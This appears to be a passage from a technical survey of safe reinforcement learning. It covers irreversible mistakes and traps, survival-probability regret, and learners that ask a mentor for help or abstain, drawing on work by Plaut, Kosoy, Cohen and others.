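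SOOPER also relies on a reset after every episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

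## Irreversible mistakes and learners that can ask for help

If the delivery robot falls down a flight of stairs, it cannot make another trip and do better. Most bounds on regret and violation exclude such cases by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake.

### How the usual bounds assume recovery

The assumption takes several forms. In a bandit, one round's action does not affect the next round, and no single action can cause more than a fixed loss. In an episodic CMDP, the learner returns to the start after H steps, whatever it has done. For a process that runs continuously, such as a radio transmitter, theorists usually assume that the learner can get from any state to any other.

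A two-state example from Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows what these assumptions exclude. In the first state, action a earns 1 and keeps the learner there, while action b sends it to the second state, a *trap*, where it earns 0 forever. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. The learner has no data before its first action, so in at least one of the environments it enters the trap with probability 1/2 or more. Over 10,000 steps, it loses about 5,000 in reward on average. In the two-world argument for bandits, the learner could tell the worlds apart in a few hundred trials with a modest loss, but here it may lose all future reward on the first trial.

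Some definitions of regret compare the learner at each step with the best policy from its current state. Once the learner is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so it incurs no further regret. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that approach this standard in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless some course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses any ability to do so, which the paper counts as incapacitation.

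### Why a constant violation bound is not enough

Suppose the cost of a trip is the probability that the robot falls, and the budget is zero. The positive-part violation is the sum of these probabilities over all trips. A bound of 5 on that sum for runs of any length would be far tighter than the constant bounds for CMDPs. But it allows 1,000 trips with a 0.5% risk each, and the robot would survive all of them with probability 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. It also allows a first trip on which the robot is certain to fall. To survive the whole run with probability 99%, the robot has to keep the sum to about 0.01.

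Sometimes the learner can take a few losses before the process ends. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the learner starts with a reserve of money and must stop if the money runs out. If no single arm gives the learner a positive chance of playing forever, no strategy for switching between arms does either.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) model a learner that tries to maximize its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

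When the learner asks, it sees the mentor's action for the current input and takes that action. It never observes a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret compares the learner with the mentor on the same inputs:

regret = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the learner's payoffs).

If the mentor is always safe, an expected regret of 0.01 means that the learner survives with probability at least 99%.

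A product is stricter than the geometric mean that *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses. If the payoff is 0.999 in each of 10,000 rounds, the geometric mean is 0.999, but the product, which is the probability of survival, is about 0.005%. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that averaging over the algorithm's random choices before multiplying can also mislead. Suppose every run has a catastrophe in one of two rounds, and either round is equally likely. The average payoff in each round is 1/2, so the geometric mean of the averages is also 1/2, although no run survives.

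### Why occasional questions can fail

A mentor is not enough by itself. Let Q be the expected number of queries in T rounds, and let L limit how quickly the danger of an action can change as the input changes. Plaut and colleagues prove that if Q grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret is at least of order

L√(T/(Q + 1)),

which grows without limit. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the learner's probability of survival in the worst case tends to zero.

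The proof uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With a million rounds and 1,000 queries, the construction has about 32,000 sections. At least 97% of them never receive a query, and in those the learner picks the wrong action about half the time. When L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of about 8 in a million. The learner takes about 480,000 wrong actions, so its probability of survival is about 2%. With 100 million rounds and 10,000 queries, the probability of survival is about 4 in a million.

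The proof works only with an intermediate number of sections. With only a few, the learner could ask about each one. With as many sections as rounds, the limit L would make each mistake so mild that the construction would give only a constant lower bound on regret.

### When the learner can stop asking

In that construction, the mentor's policy becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive theorem assumes that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm. Either of two conditions is enough:

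- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension* d. A learner that sees the right answer after every round can then keep its expected number of mistakes to d, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of answers. The inputs must also be random enough that they don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

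The class of policies that ignore every spot on an X-ray below some threshold size has infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can force mistake after mistake by choosing sizes closer and closer to the mentor's threshold. But the class has VC dimension 1, and sufficiently random sizes rarely fall so close to the threshold.

The learner also has to apply the mentor's advice about one input to another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*, which means that if the learner uses the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too, and with L = 0.02 per millimetre it adds at most 0.002 to the risk. The assumption would fail if the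 danger jumped at exactly 3 mm and the learner measured similarity by size alone. Without local generalization, learning can be impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are random.

The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and notes the action that policy proposes.
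2. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It looks through its record for the nearest input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Suppose each input is a single number, L is 1 and the run has a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm asks at random in 10% of rounds and makes about 100 mistakes. It acts without help only if it has a suitable answer within a distance of 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk and the total is about 0.01. Over a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each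 adds at most 0.000001, so the total falls to about 0.001.

Both the regret and the share of rounds with a query therefore tend to zero as the run gets longer. The rates become much worse when each input has several features:

| Features per input | Regret over a million rounds | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, reaching a regret of 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm replaces the policy class with a finite list and updates a weight for each entry. In the million-round example with one feature, the bound on the list's length is about 10^28 for a VC dimension of 5.

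The regret is smaller for runs planned to be longer, but it doesn't shrink during a run, because a learner compared with a perfectly safe mentor can't undo the risk it has already taken. The algorithm has to know T in advance to set the distance small enough. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick removes this requirement by running the algorithm in stages, each planned for twice as many rounds as the last. But the risk from the early stages remains, so the total no longer tends to zero. In the one-feature example, if the first stage has a million rounds, the bounds for all the stages add up to about 0.05.

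### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In the first model, the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds reward and lets actions determine the next state. The environment may contain traps and infinitely many states, and it never resets. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that earns 1 at every later step and the learner's leads to one that earns 0, the regret after T steps is T − 1.

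The proof turns an ordinary online algorithm into one for this setting in three steps, called *reductions*:

1. **Fewer answers.** The ordinary algorithm sees the right action after every round. The new one asks the mentor in about k rounds chosen at random and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k.
2. **Milder mistakes.** The learner also asks whenever it has no suitable answer within a distance ε. Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk.
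3. **Reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its total added risk in the catastrophe model.

The total risk must shrink towards zero because a single wrong action early on can deprive the learner of reward for the rest of the run. If the total risk levelled off at 0.05, the learner could lose 5% of all the reward available, however long it ran. With one feature per state, the total risk is of order T^(−1/4), so regret is of order T^(3/4). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the total risk is about 0.03, and the regret and the number of queries are each about 32,000.

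Plaut and colleagues prove the third step by splitting the regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the same states, and the second measures how much worse the learner's states are than those the mentor would have reached. The second part is harder to bound, so the proof treats a move towards worse states as a catastrophe and defines the payoffs to match. This works because the algorithm never observes payoffs. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on them, and one run satisfies the safety bound for every definition of payoffs that local generalization allows.

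With n features, regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is close to T when n is large. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs exact distances between states, and reliably recognizing unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning.

### A mentor or a safe baseline policy

A safe baseline lets the robot try new routes only because the harm from one trip is limited. If the worst case is 20 near-collisions, the robot could take the lobby on one trip in 33. If a fall counted as a million near-collisions, it could take the lobby on only about one trip in 1.7 million. A mentor removes the need for such trials. In the two-world bandit, a mentor who knows the costs and plays the best safe action would choose the new action in the good world and the known one in the bad world, so asking once would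 tell the learner which world it is in.

| | Safe baseline policy | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | a policy to fall back on | an action for any input, on request |
| What the learner needs | slack in the budget, and observations of cost | a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |
| Resets | after every episode | none |
| Standard for regret | the best safe policy | the mentor |
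| When it is available | an existing strategy or controller is safe with room to spare | a competent person is on hand and there is time to ask |

The mentor could also be a program that chose safe actions in every state, and the learner could then consult it in every round. Limiting queries matters mainly when answering them takes a person's time.

A learner measured against a mediocre mentor may remain mediocre. Kosoy's earlier algorithm can do better than its advisor, provided the advisor never enters a trap and chooses the best action with at least some small probability in every state. In an ordinary bandit, which has no traps, even an advisor that acts at random meets these conditions. However, the learner must start with a finite list of possible environments and advisors that includes the true pair. The regret bound grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the length of the list, so a list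 of 100 entries raises the bound by a factor of about 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks tends to zero. In experiments, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022) train agents to detect states they can't recover from alone, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help only when they need it.

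A person can't supervise every system or answer in time for every decision. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. Its other option is to follow an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs but may do unlimited harm on others. The policy's reward is positive at the most familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

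The algorithm abstains whenever an input is further than about ln T from the most familiar one. It divides the remaining inputs into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that this is harmful. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and L = 1, the distance limit is 13.8, so one trial can lose at most about 14. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, expected regret grows more slowly than T. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the learner has no input on which it can safely start.

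Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable. A long enough run can make up for any of them, whereas it could not make up for falling into a trap.
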